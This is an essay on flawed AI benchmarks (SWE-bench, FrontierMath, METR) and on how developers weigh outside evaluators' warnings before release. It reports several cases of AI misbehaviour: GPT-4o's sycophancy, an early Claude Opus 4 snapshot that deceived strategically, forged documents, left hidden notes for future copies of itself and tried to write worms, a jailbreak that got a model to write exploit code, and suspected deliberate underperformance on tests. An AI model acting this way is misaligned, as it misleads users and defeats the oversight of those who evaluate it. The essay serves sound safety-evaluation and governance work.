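Three independent engineers reviewed each task and still missed a lot. They all read the same descriptions and tests, and it is hard to foresee every correct fix that a test might reject. A fourth engineer reading the same material in 2024 would probably have added little. The auditors could also study 64 failed or inconsistent attempts at each task, and those attempts revealed correct fixes that the tests rejected.

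### The replacement lasted five months

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in a similar way. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task.

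The agent-led review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share at about 30% and withdrew the company's February recommendation.

The best model also scored 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. It could not have done that honestly if every broken task were impossible. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. The earlier audit was poorly suited to finding that flaw because it looked at tasks that a model often failed.

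### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 and kept almost all the problems private so models could not learn the answers from the internet. In its original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. People then checked the problems thoroughly. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

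The first reviewers were mathematicians, so they had the expertise. But checking one of these problems properly can take as long as solving it, and a reviewer who starts from the author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake. The AI models that Epoch used could attempt the whole set without getting tired.

Many of the errors seem to have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by an AI consulting company, gives GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier as about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after. The two figures come from different sources and have wide margins of error, but a difference that large is hard to explain by chance. The ranking of models stayed similar, so the errors misled people choosing between models much less than people asking how capable the models were. Like a poor harness, the errors made models look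 weaker than they were, which is worse for safety than making them look stronger.

Hardly anyone outside Epoch could have found these errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI had exclusive access to most of the problems and their solutions. Secrecy protected FrontierMath from the memorisation that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also kept the problems from other mathematicians who might have noticed a wrong answer.

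### A mistake in METR's arithmetic

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026, the calculation included a mistaken penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. Strong models fail few of METR's tasks, so there is little data to determine the long-task end of their curves, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

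METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, and the correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had apparently stood for about a year, since the method dates from March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in a dated list of changes and links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. It doesn't name the person who found the mistake.

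The remaining uncertainty is larger than the correction. In a note that METR (2026) published later that month, Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis. Most of them lowered recent models' horizons further. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. These results still lay within METR's published range of uncertainty. Task lengths are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

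In January 2026, before the mistake came to light, one of the original study's main authors warned in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. People tend to leave out such warnings when they copy a number from one chart to the next.

### Who found the errors, and how

| | Who found the error | How long it stood | What made the discovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|
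| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had created it | 18 months | Public tasks, 64 attempts at each by a strong model, and teams of engineers |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, which had recommended it | About 5 months after the recommendation | Public tasks, records of failed attempts, AI agents and engineers |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which runs it | 19 months | Access to private problems and solutions, and AI models able to check them |
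| METR's time horizons | Somebody METR has not named | About a year | Access to the code and data, which are also public |

In at least three of these cases, the organisation that found the error had also created or promoted the test. That is to these organisations' credit, but it also suggests that outsiders who relied on the tests seldom had both the access and the motive to check them. We also know only about errors that somebody admitted.

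AI models helped to find the errors in three of the four cases. Although they often make the same mistakes as each other, they don't make all the same mistakes as people. Three judges whose errors correlate at only 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones, more than Kohli's nine AI judges. For FrontierMath, a human review had missed most of the errors, an AI review flagged many of them, and a second human review checked the flags. Each step could catch errors that the previous one was likely to miss.

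### Why a known error survives

Scores on a corrected test can't be compared directly with old scores. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's old 35% on FrontierMath with a newer model's score on the corrected version would mistake part of the correction's effect for progress. Retesting every old model costs money, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. An organisation can therefore find it easier to keep a flawed test so that its scores remain comparable over time. METR had an easier choice because its mistake was in the analysis, so it could recalculate every past result from the data it had kept.

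Legal safe harbours, which protect anyone who follows an approved method, can also keep an error in place. A company that meets a harmonised standard keeps its presumption of conformity until the Commission restricts or withdraws the standard's citation, even if engineers know that one of the standard's tests is faulty. The company may lose that protection if it switches to a better test that isn't in the standard, so its lawyers will probably advise it to keep using the faulty one.

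Reputation also discourages organisations from admitting errors, because the one that does so bears all the embarrassment while everybody who uses the test benefits. A developer that has just advertised a record score has little reason to announce that the test was broken. OpenAI gave up both coding benchmarks when the best scores were about 80% and there was little improvement left to advertise. Its candour was useful, but it doesn't show that a company would give up a benchmark on which it had a large and growing lead.

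### What shortens an error's life

Publishing data and code lets strangers look for mistakes, but models can memorise a benchmark's questions once they're published. A benchmark's owner can get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by showing the private questions and answers to a few outside checkers who don't train models. Paying the checkers for each error they find would give them a reason to keep looking after the first review.

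Audits also work better on a schedule. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified only after progress stalled, when developers had already relied on it for 18 months. A yearly audit of a random sample would catch problems earlier, provided it included tasks that models pass as well as ones they fail. Otherwise it would miss tests that are too easy to satisfy, which are the more dangerous kind if a pass is supposed to show that a model is safe.

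Keeping scores comparable is a weaker excuse for not correcting a benchmark if its owner numbers each version, keeps the old one available and runs a few of the same models on both. Readers can then see how much of a change in scores comes from the correction. Epoch has kept the first version of FrontierMath online, and METR still shows its earlier series of time horizons.

A legislator can make it easier to abandon a bad test by giving each approved method an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody defends it again. The law could also let companies keep their protection when they replace a faulty test with one they can show is better. The regulator would need to be able to tell a better test from a more lenient one, because a company with a launch date to meet will be tempted to offer the lenient one.

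## When should a developer overrule outside judgement?

A company with a launch date will be tempted to trust its own staff over an evaluator who has just failed its model. Sometimes the staff will be right, since evaluators and the people who write their tests make mistakes. So the company needs a way to decide between them that doesn't depend on how badly it wants to launch.

### How much risk is worth taking

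Releasing a model makes sense if the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would then do, is less than the harm of waiting. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and holding it back until someone finds and fixes the danger would do 3, counting the company's lost sales and what users go without. If p is the probability of danger, releasing the model does 100 × p units of harm on average, so the company should release it only if p is below 3%.

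The table applies this limit to the evaluator from the earlier example, who fails 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, when one model in ten is dangerous:

| What the company has heard | Chance of danger | Decision | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | Wait | 3.6 times likelier if the model is safe |
| A pass | 2.3% | Release | 1.3 times likelier if it is dangerous |
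| A pass, after trying up to three evaluators | 5.1% | Wait | 1.8 times likelier if it is safe |
| A fail | 64% | Wait | 57 times likelier if it is safe |

The last column is easiest to calculate with odds, because new evidence multiplies them. After a fail, the odds of danger are 80 to 45, or 1.78. At the 3% limit they are 3 to 97, or 0.031. To reach the limit, the company has to divide the odds by 1.78/0.031, or about 57. It would need evidence of its own that the evaluator hadn't already considered and that is about 57 times more likely to appear if the model is safe than if it is dangerous.

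### Doubting a pass and doubting a fail

A dangerous model was four times as likely as a safe one to produce the log that worried the engineer. That is more than enough to overturn a pass, because it raises the risk from 2.3% to 8.6%. Equally strong evidence that the model is safe would not be enough to overturn a fail, because it would only lower the risk from 64% to 31%, which is still ten times the limit.

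Few companies could produce evidence strong enough to overrule an outside evaluator's failing verdict. METR notes that Anthropic, whose models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, based one judgement about automated AI research primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Answers from colleagues who use the same model and discuss it with each other are far from independent.

Showing that the evaluator made a mistake isn't enough either. If the company proves that the evaluator tested the wrong version, the failing result no longer counts, but the risk only returns to the original 10%, which is still too high. The company needs the model to pass a properly run test.

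A company should therefore treat warnings and approvals differently, mainly because a mistaken release does much more harm than a mistaken delay. This difference disappears when the harm from a release is small. If a dangerous model would do only 4 units of harm, the limit is 75% and the company can release a model that has just failed. A selfish company would reason the same way if it expected to bear only 4 of the 100 units itself, so the calculation protects the public only if the company counts harm to everyone.

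The limit also holds only if waiting removes the danger. If further work would catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is half as effective and the limit doubles to 6%. Some dangers exist even before release. After employees at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release safely, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

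### What a false alarm costs

If every warning worked as a veto, alarmists could block a great deal of useful work. Nobody blames an evaluator for a catastrophe caused by a model it failed, so an evaluator that wants to protect its reputation could fail nearly every model.

The same arithmetic handles this better than a veto does. Suppose an evaluator fails 80% of dangerous models but also 60% of safe ones. A fail from this evaluator raises the risk that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 12.9%. Evidence about five times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous would bring the risk back down to the limit, and one pass from the more careful evaluator would almost be enough. So a company may reasonably overrule an evaluator with a record of false alarms, provided the company knows that record and didn't invent it after seeing the verdict.

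A warning can also be accurate but much less serious than it sounds. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. It had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

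Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the gap the Amazon researchers found in the safeguards was real but gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Users lost the model for 19 days. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

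Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had good reason to want the warning to look minor. It adds that researchers at the US government's CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't mean they agreed this particular gap was harmless.

Anthropic, Amazon and several other companies have begun to draft a scale for grading such findings. It measures how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could discover it. The scale would let a company or a government respond to a minor gap without shutting down the whole model. But the companies drafting it sell the affected models, so someone else should check the thresholds between grades.

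### Good numbers and a bad feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were OpenAI's own employees, not outsiders, but the company faced the same kind of choice between an expert's warning and favourable numbers.

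OpenAI chose the numbers, which its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

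Users' approval provided almost no evidence about whether the update was sycophantic. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a good result was at least as likely from a sycophantic model as from an honest one. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy, so users' preferences helped cause the fault as well as approve the update. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

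Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. That seems right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. A vague feeling is good evidence only if testers seldom have it about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often they do. The stronger argument for waiting is that it would have done little harm. OpenAI could have spent a few days asking the testers what felt wrong, and few people would have missed a change to the model's personality. It has since committed to blocking launches on this kind of evidence even when the metrics look good.

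### Testing again after a fix

Anthropic hired Apollo Research in 2025 to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved before training was complete. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

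Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the report on testing that a developer releases alongside a model. It accepted most of Apollo's findings, which resembled its own, and called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. But it attributed the findings largely to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used typical instructions to be helpful and honest. Anthropic trained the model further to make it less willing to obey harmful instructions, then released it.

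Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had tested, so strictly speaking it did not overrule Apollo. But it relied on its own judgement that the fix had worked. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and inferred an improvement from similar scenarios of its own. Apollo had already built its tests, so running them again would probably have taken little effort for the reassurance they could have given. The final model may well have been safe enough, and METR later agreed that its risk of sabotage was very low, but Anthropic did not have METR's opinion when it decided to release the model.

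In a case from late 2026 that went better, OpenAI responded to an outside warning by repairing its model and having the same outsiders check the repair, which took a week or two. SecureBio received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Four days later it reported that one version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused to help with evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request in that test with the filters still off. OpenAI released it on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault mainly weakened a second line of defence.

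Even a repeated test can mislead if the developer has trained the model specifically to pass it. Evaluators can guard against this by holding back some questions for the second round.

Outside evaluators also disagreed about how capable GPT-6.2 Astra was. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Of the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Zvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. When outside evaluators disagree, a developer has to choose which ones to defer to. A success reveals more about a model's abilities than a failure does, so the developer should plan its safeguards around the highest result unless it can show what that evaluator got wrong.

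### Decisions nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often developers are right to overrule a warning, because the public learns about only some of the warnings that developers overrule. The GPT-4o update failed in front of millions of people. Apollo's advice is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. If a company overrules an evaluator and nothing visible happens, neither has much reason to mention it. Evaluators may also leave out embarrassing details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies.

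Warnings that a company heeds are also hard to learn from. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Nobody will find out how the model would have affected the public.

It can also be unclear which warning changed a developer's mind. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed an erotic mode for ChatGPT in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get access, and the company's age checks were misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI shelved the plan in March, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff and investors had also objected, so the advisers'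 opposition alone might not have been enough.

### Keeping deference correctable

A company that relies on evaluators needs a way to discover when it shouldn't have. It can start by having staff write down how likely they think the model is to be dangerous, and why, before they see the evaluator's verdict, because afterwards they can't tell how much of their opinion is their own. Written estimates also build up a record that the company can compare with what happened. If OpenAI's testers had put a number on their unease before each update, the company could have learned how well that unease predicted problems. Managers should also set the acceptable level of risk before the verdict, because they will be tempted to raise it if the model fails.

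When a company overrules a warning, it should publish the warning, its reasons, and what evidence would show that the decision was wrong. The Claude Opus 4 system card included much of this, and outsiders can criticise the missing retest only because Anthropic admitted to it. A company that can't publish its reasons without helping attackers could give them to a regulator instead. A company needs to explain less when it overrules a pass, since the usual result is a delay at its own expense.

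Findings also need expiry dates. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and promised an updated review if Anthropic's changes to the public version materially affected METR's opinions. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A pass should therefore lapse if the company retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens its monitoring, and after a fixed period even if nothing obvious has changed. A warning should stand until somebody tests the model again, because time alone doesn't make a dangerous model safe.

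The arithmetic depends on the evaluator's error rates, which a developer can estimate by planting dangerous behaviour for the evaluator to find. In the example, a pass brings the risk below 3% only if the evaluator catches at least 74% of dangerous models. If it finds 16 of 20 planted cases, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The developer still can't tell whether a pass brings the risk below 3%, and would need roughly 150 cases to be reasonably sure. Training 150 dangerous models would be expensive. Mixing doctored transcripts in with real ones would be much cheaper, and would at least test how well the evaluator reads transcripts. A third party should keep the list of planted cases, so that the developer can't tip off an evaluator it likes. The set should also include harmless cases, because otherwise an evaluator that flagged every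 case as dangerous would get a perfect score.
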